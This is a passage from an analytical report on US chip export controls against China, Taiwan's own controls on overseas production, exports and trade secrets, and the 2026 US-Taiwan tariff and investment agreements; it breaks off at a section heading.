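The light source also has to be powerful enough to expose wafers quickly. In the fall of 2026, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a source that it says produces more than 15 watts, though the device was switched off. Early versions of ASML's current series delivered 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for high-volume production, according to *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* in Tom's Hardware. The gap is probably wider than these figures suggest, because Langdao seems to measure the light where it is created, before some of it is lost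 on the way through the machine. The company expects to bring its source to market in another three to five years.

Even with a working EUV machine, China's chipmakers would face further delay. TSMC took years to learn to use EUV in volume production, even with help from ASML's engineers. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will help SMIC before 2031.

### What would have happened without the controls

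Huawei's history is the best guide to what would have happened without the controls. Before the United States cut it off in 2020, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, along with Apple, one of the first for its 5-nanometer process. Without the controls, it would probably be ordering 3-nanometer AI processors from TSMC today and using Korean memory with them. It is less clear how SMIC would have done. With EUV machines, it could have avoided quadruple patterning, but Samsung and Intel both have the machines and have still had poor yields.

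Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought far more from Nvidia. Until late 2023, China and a few other restricted destinations provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would equal about 5 million H100s, more than five times what Huawei will make. The controls on chip sales deny China more computing power than the controls on chipmaking machines do. But the sales controls depend on the machine controls, because a Chinese industry with EUV machines and plentiful HBM could eventually replace the chips Nvidia is not allowed to sell. Loosening the sales controls can quickly undo much of their effect. The 879,000 chips already approved for China have about as much computing power as everything Huawei will make this year.

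The controls have held back China's chipmaking. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years. Chinese AI has suffered less because its developers can also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Knowing how much computing power China has helps in judging how much of its models' lag comes from a shortage of it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips China could have obtained and reached a total equal to 2.8 million H100s. A second ChinaTalk analysis reached the same total by working backward from the computing power needed to train and run China's models. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the second analysis found about 558,000 H100s' worth of work and reached its total by assuming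 that 20 percent of the fleet is busy at any time. At 30 percent the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it would be 5.6 million.

If 2.8 million is right, China has about a sixth of the world total of 17.1 million, and everyone else has about five times as much. At recent growth rates of 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year, fivefold growth takes 16 to 20 months, so China lags by about that long. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60 percent to China's computing power, which would reduce the lag to between 10 and 13 months.

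Both results are longer than the seven months by which Chinese models actually trail. The shortage of computing power is large enough to explain the whole gap, and Chinese developers seem to make up for part of the shortage in other ways, such as using published research, training on the outputs of US models and writing more efficient software. This test is rough because national totals do not show how much computing power goes into any one model, and nobody has separated the effect of computing power from the effects of talent, data and strategy.

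Model scores also understate the harm, since a developer with few chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Training has been the hardest task to move to Chinese hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's processors, with Huawei engineers helping on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. It then designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Alibaba and Tencent were offering it within hours, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports.

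### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it had lacked. SMIC was using only 68 percent of its capacity in early 2023. By the second quarter of 2026 it was using 94 percent and raising prices. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes this mainly to export controls. Chinese technology executives surveyed in June planned to spend 46 percent of their AI-processor budgets on local chips over the following year, up from 30 percent. Chinese suppliers' share of China's chipmaking tool market has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter.

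*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who say the shift to domestic chips is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, relaxing the rules would not win the market back.

SMIC's profits are weak evidence of progress at the leading edge, though. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the surge in demand was mostly for power-management chips and other supporting parts for AI servers, which do not need advanced processes. China had also been subsidizing its chip industry for years before the 2022 controls, and its government has limited purchases of Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed them.

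The controls probably brought forward investment in Chinese tools and software, and SMIC's methods are spreading. The government has told SMIC to license its two newest 7-nanometer-class processes to another foundry group, Hua Hong, so sanctions that target SMIC alone will matter less. Despite this faster progress toward self-sufficiency, China still makes far fewer chips than it needs. The controls deny China computing power now but may leave it with a stronger, more independent industry in the 2030s. People who expect the next few years of AI to be decisive therefore have more reason to support the controls than people who expect a long contest.

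### China's countermeasures and the truce

Beijing has adopted rules to reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies, with exceptions for advanced production lines where no Chinese machine was good enough. The government also wants chipmakers to get 70 percent of their silicon wafers domestically in 2026.

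Other Chinese measures put pressure on the United States. In August 2023, China began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and fiber-optic equipment. In December 2024, a day after BIS added HBM to its control list, China banned exports of both metals, along with antimony, to the United States. China refines 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. The ban caused shortages, and some US companies brought in supplies through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025).

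China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, had more effect. China imposed them on seven rare earths in April 2025 and extended them in October. Washington made concessions twice. In the summer of 2025, as part of a deal tied to rare earths, it lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed less than two months earlier. On October 30, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, under which China suspended its October rare-earth rules and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year.

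BIS had issued that rule a month earlier. It extended the license requirements for companies on the Entity List and certain other US lists to any foreign company in which they own at least 50 percent, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. SMIC and Huawei are both on the Entity List, but a legally separate subsidiary can escape the restrictions unless BIS lists it too. SemiAnalysis notes that export controls do not cover all the fabs Huawei is building. The suspension therefore leaves open one of the easier ways for Chinese chipmakers to get foreign equipment.

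The one-year suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. In September the two governments agreed to extend the truce to January 10, 2027, and BIS extended its suspension of the rule to the same date, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. China's pause on the October rare-earth rules also runs until January 10. Its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until January 27, though exporters still need licenses and may not supply the US military, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

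On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 of its own AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology already released as open source would be exempt. The draft would protect Chinese know-how but poses little threat to US chip supplies.

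Mineral exports remain China's stronger source of leverage, but it has been cautious about restricting them again. When BIS tightened its rules on foundries and overseas data centers in mid-November, China's commerce ministry said the move violated understandings between the US and Chinese leaders and threatened countermeasures. But about a week later, the ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban, according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* in The Straits Times.

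## Taiwan's own controls on chips and manufacturing technology

The US controls apply to TSMC because its fabs use American machines and software. Under Taiwan's own controls, the government reviews chipmakers' investments abroad, licenses exports of sensitive goods and prosecutes people who leak trade secrets. Some of these controls are much stricter than others. In 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer to ten years in prison for collecting TSMC's 2-nanometer secrets to help a Japanese supplier. In early December of that year, shipping Nvidia's best AI servers from Taiwan to China without permission was still not a crime under Taiwan's export law.

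### Moving manufacturing processes abroad

In November 2024, J.W. Kuo, then Taiwan's minister of economic affairs, told a legislative committee that TSMC could not "currently" make 2-nanometer chips overseas because Taiwan had regulations to protect its technology. According to *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas* (Tom's Hardware), Taiwanese chipmakers could use only previous-generation processes in their foreign fabs. Two months later, Kuo told reporters that "those were old rules" and that private businesses should make their own decisions. Data Center Dynamics reported that the government had lifted the restriction.

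Kuo could change position easily because the limit had little basis in written law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, Taiwan's regulations at the time did not explicitly restrict the export of manufacturing processes. They did allow the government to review companies' overseas investments.

Taiwan's parliament strengthened the legal basis for reviewing overseas investments in 2025, after TSMC had raised its planned US investment from $65 billion to $165 billion. The amended Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act requires companies to get approval for major investments abroad. The economics ministry can refuse a project, approve part of it or attach conditions if it threatens national security, harms economic development, breaks treaty obligations or leaves a major labor dispute unresolved. If one of these problems arises later, the ministry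 can order the company to fix it and, in serious cases, revoke the approval.

A company that invests without approval faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million (about $1,500 to $31,000). One that fails to fix a problem faces repeated fines of up to NT$10 million (about $310,000). These fines are small for a company spending $165 billion, so losing its approval is a much greater threat.

Article 22 does not specify process generations. According to heise's *Now official*, its wording is general, and the premier, Cho Jung-tai, supplied the specific limit when parliament passed the amendment. This limit, known as N-1, requires a fab abroad to be at least one generation behind the best process in Taiwan. In late 2025 officials stated a stricter standard for reviewing projects, N-2, which requires a gap of two generations.

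The approval requirement and the grounds for refusal are therefore law, while N-1 and N-2 are policies that the government can tighten or relax without a parliamentary vote. Kuo's statements were only a minister's remarks. It is unclear whether all of the amendment has taken effect. The ministry first had to revise its detailed regulations, which Tom's Hardware expected to take until at least late 2025. In July 2026, cabinet spokesperson Lee Hui-chih described the policy more loosely, saying the government would keep the largest production capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete supply chain in Taiwan, 台灣好新聞 reported.

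### When Arizona could make 2-nanometer chips

Both limits depend on what counts as a generation, and A16 is hard to classify. It adds backside power delivery to N2's nanosheet transistors, so officials could treat it as a new generation or as a version of N2.

The table shows when TSMC could start using each process abroad. It assumes that TSMC may do so once enough newer generations are in volume production in Taiwan, and that the company keeps to its schedule of A16 in 2027 and A14 in 2028. The table lists the generation after A14 in about 2031 because N2 and A14 are about three years apart.

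| Process | N-1, if A16 is a new generation | N-1, if A16 is a version of N2 | N-2, if A16 is a new generation | N-2, if A16 is a version of N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | 2027 | 2028 |
| N2 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 | About 2031 |
| A16 | 2028 | 2028 | About 2031 | About 2031 |

TSMC's current production in Arizona uses a 4-nanometer process, two generations behind N2, and meets both the N-1 and N-2 standards. The company originally planned to make 2-nanometer chips there in 2028. N-1 would allow this whether or not A16 counts as a generation, but if it does not, TSMC would first have to start A14 production in Taiwan on time. Under N-2, Arizona could get N2 in 2028 if A16 counts, but might have to wait until about 2031 if it does not.

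Data Center Dynamics treated A16 as the next generation when it described the older rule. Technically, A16 looks more like a version of N2, because it uses the same kind of transistor and is at most 10 percent denser than N2P. Tom's Hardware also notes that N2P and A16 will both be flagship processes for a time, so the government could choose to restrict either or both.

N-2 could also affect Japan. In March 2026 Taiwan's investment review commission disclosed that TSMC had applied to switch its second fab in Kumamoto to a 3-nanometer process. 聯合新聞網's *投審會核准台積電300億美元投資案* gives a planned capacity of 15,000 wafers a month, with production starting in 2028. N-1 already permits the switch, but if A16 does not count as a generation, N-2 would permit it only once A14 was in production.

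So far, Taiwan's limits have mostly matched what TSMC would do anyway. TSMC develops each process at its research centers in Taiwan, starts production nearby and moves the process abroad years later, once production runs smoothly. The limits would matter more if US pressure or demand led TSMC to shorten that delay.

The investment review is also an indirect way to control technology. In July 2026 the commission approved another $20 billion for TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, its sixth approval since late 2020, bringing the total to $44 billion. An official quoted in 聯合新聞網's *台積增資美200億美元 准了 投審會同意建置12吋及先進封裝廠* said the commission examines the subsidiary's share capital. Some of the promised $165 billion might come from loans raised overseas, which would not necessarily need the commission's approval. A company could therefore pay for much of a foreign fab without seeking further approval, although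 the conditions on earlier approvals might still apply.

### Exporting chips and equipment

Under the Foreign Trade Act, the economics ministry publishes a list of "strategic high-tech commodities", goods and technologies with both military and civilian uses. Companies need a permit to export them from the International Trade Administration, which checks whether the sale could contribute to weapons programs. The list largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar international agreements. In February 2026 the ministry added 18 items, including quantum computers, high-end 3D printers and some chipmaking equipment, according to 聯合新聞網's *經濟部：先進半導體設備等18項高科技產品納出口管制*. The additions also covered technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the type used in TSMC's 2-nanometer chips.

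Taiwan keeps a separate list of more than 11,660 foreign organizations and people. It added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need permits to export to them. Experts quoted in *Taiwan puts companies behind China’s AI ambitions on export control list* (Liu, 2025) called the step largely symbolic because US rules already restricted both companies. The listing gave Taiwan its own legal basis for stopping a sale. Min-yen Chiang, a fellow at a government-funded think tank in Taipei, said Taiwan was the second country after the United States to list the two companies publicly.

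The penalty for exporting a listed item without a permit depends on the destination. If the destination is a "restricted area" for that item, the exporter can face up to five years in prison. For any other destination, the penalty is a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million (about $1,900 to $92,500). Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS, explains that China is a restricted area for only 12 kinds of wafer-making equipment, such as polishing machines, and not for chips.

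This gap dates from a time when Taiwan worried more about competition than about AI. The head of the International Trade Administration told legislators in June 2026 that the 12 items were meant to protect Taiwanese industry's competitive advantage. Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), added that Taiwanese companies used to ship chips to China for assembly into products for the US market, according to 聯合新聞網. Taiwan wanted that trade to continue but did not want China to learn to make advanced wafers itself.

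Smugglers can now exploit a gap in Taiwanese law. Officials warn exporters that a sale may break US rules, but to charge a smuggler, prosecutors have to find some other Taiwanese law that the smuggler has broken. US authorities have accused three people from the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Taiwanese authorities later raided the company's Taipei offices in an investigation into smuggled Nvidia B300s, which led to the indictment of nine people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

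### The October 2026 plan

Kung Ming-hsin, who succeeded Kuo as economics minister, said in an interview on October 12, 2026, that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its control list. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that he gave no starting date. Once the products are listed, shipping them to China without permission would be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. The fine is about a tenth of the asking price in China for one server with eight H200s, so the prison term would be the main deterrent.

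The plan had not taken effect by early December. After reports that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments, the ministry said it was still studying how to widen the controls, according to NOWnews. Two of the companies named in the reports said their server businesses were operating normally.

According to the ministry's account in 聯合新聞網, Taiwan committed in its 2026 trade agreement with the US to keeping advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and computing products from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also committed to aligning its rules with US rules, including the foreign direct product rule, and to enforcing them with criminal as well as administrative penalties. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, describes the aim as preventing Taiwan from becoming a loophole. Once the rules are aligned, Taiwanese prosecutors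 could act against shipments that currently break only US law.

The ministry may be able to act without parliament. Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, told a legislative hearing on November 2 that the Foreign Trade Act already allows the ministry to make China a restricted area for chips by issuing a notice. He added that Taiwan's list has no equivalent to 3A090, the US entry for AI chips. Kung had said in September that his ministry was largely ready and that national security agencies were setting the pace, 聯合新聞網 reported. The delay therefore seems to be due more to government caution than to a lack of legal power.

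DPP legislators want to write the controls into the act anyway. Their bill would ban exporting specified chips, wafer materials, components and equipment to China without a license. Offenders could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, even if the goods went through a third country. 聯合新聞網 reports that the ministry has not opposed the bill.

Several lawyers at the hearing preferred to let the ministry adjust its list as circumstances changed. They also wanted the law to distinguish exporters who knowingly supply a smuggler from those deceived by their customers. Many Taiwanese exporters are small companies that cannot easily trace a chip through a chain of foreign buyers. 聯合新聞網 reports that Lin, by contrast, thought the existing fines were too low and wanted them to rise with the value of the goods. He also wanted the law to cover software and technical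 knowledge.

A case involving Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, shows how hard it can be to trace exported servers. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai company had used AI equipment as collateral for a 96-million-yuan bank loan. One serial number in the loan documents belonged to an Nvidia GB300 server that Gigabyte had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Peoplenews.tw's *技嘉GB300捲流向中國疑雲 國科會：配合美國、遵守國際規範* reports that Gigabyte said it had obtained the necessary permits and was asking the customer what had happened to the machine. A Taiwanese ban on direct exports to China would not have stopped that shipment. Investigators would need to show who sent the server onward and what the exporter knew.

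### Protecting trade secrets

Permits and customs checks do little to stop an engineer from leaking trade secrets by photographing a screen. In May 2022 Taiwan's parliament amended the National Security Act to punish the theft or leaking of trade secrets that involve "national core key technologies", a list of technologies the government considers vital. The law applies to anyone who helps China, another foreign country or a hostile foreign force get such secrets. The prison term is at least five years and at most 12, and a court can instead impose a fine of between NT$5 million and NT$100 million, according to Taipei Times' *Penalties set for economic espionage* (2022). People who work with core technologies can also be fined if they travel to China without permission.

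The list includes processes more advanced than 14 nanometers, along with key gases, chemicals and equipment for them. TSMC's 7-, 5-, 3- and 2-nanometer processes all qualify. At the time of the amendment, a legislator from the Taiwan People's Party urged the government to define core technologies carefully, so that the law would not hold back industry.

Prosecutors brought the first case involving these technologies in August 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). The main defendant, Chen Li-ming, had been a TSMC engineer before he joined the marketing department of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which supplies TSMC with chipmaking machines. 快科技 reported that, starting in 2023, Chen met former colleagues in restaurants and homes and persuaded them to log in to TSMC's database remotely while someone photographed the screen with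 a phone. They collected more than ten confidential documents this way.

The secrets leaked from TSMC included information about etching equipment for 2-nanometer chips, according to Коммерсантъ's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*. They could have helped Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC. TSMC discovered the leak in an internal investigation and reported it to the authorities on July 8, 2025.

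On April 27, 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other former TSMC employees to six, three and two years. A former Tokyo Electron employee who had destroyed evidence received a suspended sentence of ten months. The court fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million ($4.8 million). On July 30, the Supreme Court rejected appeals from the two men with the longest sentences, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

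Chen's sentence is near the top of the legal range, although he was not working for China. Chan (2026), in *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*, reports that the judge thought Chen mainly wanted to improve his performance at work but still found that he had put Taiwan's economic security at risk. Neither the court nor Tokyo Electron's investigation found that the company had organized the theft. The case suggests that Taiwanese courts will severely punish leaks to a company from a friendly country, even one that supplies TSMC.

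In July 2026, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports an alleged link to a Chinese company that analyzes semiconductor materials. Prosecutors said the case grew out of an investigation into a suspected espionage network with ties to the Chinese military.

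### How strict the rules should be

Washington wants Taiwan to tighten its controls on exports to China and relax them for the United States. Chiang said US officials had long hoped Taiwan would take more initiative on sensitive exports instead of just following their lead. Trump wants the United States to have half of the chip market by the end of his term, which would require TSMC to move production faster than N-2 might allow.

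Taiwan's government accepts much of the first demand but has been slow to act on it. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that leaders in Taipei were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market. The ministry also questions how much border controls can achieve. AI chips are small, valuable and easy to smuggle, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad without importing any chips.

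The government tries to satisfy Washington on moving production without appearing to give away Taiwan's lead. Lee said the government respected TSMC's decision to invest more in the United States and would review the plans. Kung argued that the United States could never match the 16 fabs that TSMC was planning or building in Taiwan, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積增資亞利桑那廠200億美元 經長：台灣產能仍第一*. However, the number of fabs does not determine when TSMC may move its newest processes abroad.

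TSMC supports strict protection of its secrets and says it has "zero tolerance" for violations. It has said less about limits on its business. Three TSMC representatives attended the November hearing on chip exports but did not speak, 聯合新聞網 reported. Clear Taiwanese rules could help TSMC refuse suspicious orders, but binding limits on overseas production would make it harder to satisfy US customers and the US government.

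In February 2026 the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), announced a bill that would keep the most advanced research and production in Taiwan, limit the size of overseas factories and require parliament's approval before advanced chip technology could go to any country. Wang and Shih (2026), in *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports*, note that the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together have a majority in parliament. If they passed the bill, officials could no longer clear N2 for Arizona simply by deciding that A16 counts as a new generation.

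## Tariffs and the 2026 trade agreement

The United States has relied mainly on the threat of a tariff to press Taiwan to let chip production move overseas. By early December 2026, President Trump had not imposed the broad chip tariff he raised as a possibility in January, but Taiwan had already bargained for relief from it. Under a memorandum of understanding, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and those that build fabs there may import a set quantity of chips duty-free.

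### What the chip investigation found

Section 232, the law on imports that threaten national security, gives the Commerce Department 270 days to investigate and report. If the department finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide how to respond, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). The department opened its chip investigation in April 2025 and sent Trump its report on December 22. The investigation covered old and new chips, bare wafers, chipmaking machines and "derivative products", a loose category that can include servers and other goods containing chips.

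Trump's January 14 proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), gives the Commerce Department's main findings. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but "fully manufactures" only about 10 percent of those it needs. "Fully" presumably excludes dies made in US fabs but packaged in Asia. The department concluded that a disruption to imports could strain industry and the armed forces. It had not published its report when Trump acted, so outsiders could not check the 10 percent figure or see how officials had weighed the cost of a tariff.

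### A tariff in two phases

Trump adopted a two-phase plan. In the first phase, he ordered negotiations with other governments and imposed the 25 percent tariff on AI chips such as the H200. For the second phase, which would follow the negotiations, the Commerce Department recommended broad tariffs at a "significant" rate, with an offset program that would lower them for companies investing in US chip production. Trump said only that he might impose these tariffs, depending on how the talks went. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) calls the result a "tariffs-for-investment" framework.

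The threat of tariffs can return after an agreement is signed. Section 232 lets the president take other action if negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, a period that ended on July 13, 2026. He can also act if an agreement proves ineffective or the other side does not carry it out. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in January that Taiwanese chip companies could face a 100 percent tariff "if they don't build in America", according to Fortune's *US Taiwan reach a chippy new trade agreement* (2026).

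### The January memorandum

The two sides' unofficial embassies signed the memorandum on January 15, the day after the proclamation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* lists two separate commitments of at least $250 billion each. Taiwanese companies are to make new direct investments in US chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan is to provide credit guarantees, which are promises to repay lenders if the companies they finance cannot.

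Taiwan describes its obligations more modestly. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the negotiations, says companies will plan their own investments and the guarantees will total at most $250 billion, in five stages, according to UDN's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看*. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* warned early on that the US wording "at least" reads as a minimum and would change what Washington expects. The first stage has a fund of $1.25 billion. If the five stages are equal, that fund would have to back $50 billion of loans, 40 times its size.

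In return, the United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent and to cap Section 232 duties on Taiwanese auto parts and wood products at the same rate. It also offered quotas for chips.

### How the quotas work

A Taiwanese company that is building a US fab may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the fab is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. The table applies these limits to a fab designed for 100,000 wafers a month.

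| Wafers a month | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the US fab | 0 | 100,000 |
| Duty-free imports | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Total duty-free supply | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The quota shrinks by the amount the new fab can make, so the company can supply US customers with 250,000 wafers a month duty-free in both periods. This assumes that the fab runs at full capacity and sells everything in the United States. The larger quota lasts only for a construction period that US officials approve, so a company that finished late could lose part of its quota before the fab had any output to make up for the loss.

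Cheng says in UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅* that imports above the quota would face a tariff of at most 15 percent, or less if the United States sets a lower general rate. If US customers needed 300,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each, the company would pay 15 percent on the 50,000 above the quota, or $150 million a month. It is unclear what a Taiwanese company without a US fab would pay. Cheng presents the 15 percent ceiling as Taiwan's rate, but the U.S. Department of Commerce offers the lower rate to companies that are building US capacity, and Lutnick has threatened the others with a 100 percent tariff.

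Mark Li, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, calculated that all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be duty-free once it had 40 percent of its capacity in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. The figure follows from the quota for completed fabs. If u is the US share of TSMC's capacity, 1 − u is the share elsewhere. If every wafer made elsewhere went to the United States, the quota would cover them all when

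1 − u ≤ 1.5u

This gives u ≥ 1 ÷ 2.5, or at least 40 percent. TSMC's capacity in 2025 was about 1.4 million wafers a month, so it would need US fabs that could make at least 560,000 wafers a month.

The actual requirement is lower because many of TSMC's chips never go to the United States, or arrive only inside other products. If a share s of the wafers made outside the United States goes there directly, the condition becomes s(1 − u) ≤ 1.5u, or u ≥ s ÷ (s + 1.5).

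| Share of wafers made elsewhere that goes directly to the United States | US share of capacity needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 10% | 6% |

North American companies provide 75 percent of TSMC's revenue, but usually have their chips sent elsewhere first. UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reports that people in Taiwan's chip industry say they ship mainly to assembly companies, so the customers who import the finished phones and computers have to worry about the tariff. In January the Financial Times put TSMC's planned advanced capacity in the United States at about 10 percent of its existing global capacity. A US share of 10 percent would cover direct shipments of up to a sixth of the wafers made elsewhere (1.5 × 0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.17). That may be enough if the tariff applies only to chips, but it would be much less adequate if the tariff also applied to phones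 and servers. Officials would then need a way to count the chips inside them.

According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department was preparing to let TSMC pass its tariff exemptions on to US customers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### The February agreement

The broader Agreement on Reciprocal Trade followed on February 12, as Hsiao reports in *A tariff truce with teeth*. Taiwan agreed to remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers and to accept cars built to US safety standards. It also plans to buy $84.8 billion worth of US energy, aircraft and power equipment from 2025 through 2029. The United States agreed to charge most Taiwanese goods a total tariff of 15 percent, or the ordinary tariff that applies to most trading partners if that is higher.

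The chip quotas are not part of this agreement. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the two sides only "take note of" the January memorandum, in which the United States confirmed that Taiwan would get preferential treatment on chips.

Taiwan's legislature has not approved either document. The agreement cannot take effect until legislators review it, but Premier Cho Jung-tai says the memorandum does not need their consent and the government only has to send them a copy. Legislators had not received either text on December 4, according to UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*. Cheng says the cabinet will submit both when US tariff rates are final.

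The government has started to carry out the memorandum anyway. It began taking applications for guarantees at the end of July and has committed $800 million to the first stage. Taiwan's tariff cuts on US cars and other goods still need approval from the legislature, where the opposition has a majority and many members worry that the chip industry will leave.

### What survived the Supreme Court's ruling

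The Supreme Court's February ruling removed the legal basis for the general tariff that Taiwan had negotiated down to 15 percent. The administration has been rebuilding its tariffs under other laws, as 張 (2026) reports in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*.

| Period | Legal basis | General tariff on Taiwanese goods |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 2026 | Emergency powers | 20%, with a cut to 15% agreed |
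| Until July 24, 2026 | Section 122 of the Trade Act (temporary) | 10% on top of the ordinary tariff |
| Since July 24, 2026 | Section 301, over forced labor | 10%, including the ordinary tariff |
| Proposed for 2027 | Section 301, over excess factory capacity | Up to 15%, including the ordinary tariff |

Taiwan therefore currently faces a lower rate than the one it negotiated. Cheng expects the proposed 15 percent to replace the current 10 percent, restoring the agreed terms, and she says the two sides do not need to sign the agreement again. But Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) points out that the official notices do not explain how to combine the various duties. The US Trade Representative has also proposed a rate of up to 25 percent if it finds Taiwan's commitments unsatisfactory. Hearings begin on January 25, 2027.

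Chips, AI servers, phones, personal computers and most chipmaking machines are exempt from the proposed duties, which Cheng says would affect just over 20 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States. The US Trade Representative justified the duties by criticizing Taiwan for using industrial plans and special financing to support high-tech manufacturing, but exempted the most successful products of that policy. In the memorandum, the United States had itself asked Taiwan for government-backed financing to build fabs in the United States.

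The memorandum survived because the ruling did not affect Section 232. The United States began applying the memorandum's terms for auto parts, wood products and some other goods in May.

### Where the broad chip tariff stands

As of November 26, the United States had still not announced the broad chip tariff, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. In September Lutnick said the administration was working on a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and those that do not build there should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). In August Trump signed a separate 15 percent duty on polysilicon, the purified silicon used in wafers and solar panels, effective December 4, according to Chuang's *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*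 (2026).

In June, Cheng said she wanted to settle the quotas and a list of exempt goods before a chip tariff came, and that until they were settled, "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). The list was still under negotiation on December 4. Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin hopes it will cover the Taiwanese companies that supply chipmakers with materials and machine tools.

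The amount the tariff raises depends on which products it covers. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Taiwan's exports to the United States at $198 billion in 2025, and chips and other technology products make up more than 70 percent of that total. A 15 percent tariff on all these technology products would raise about $21 billion a year before any quotas.

### The request for a 50-50 split

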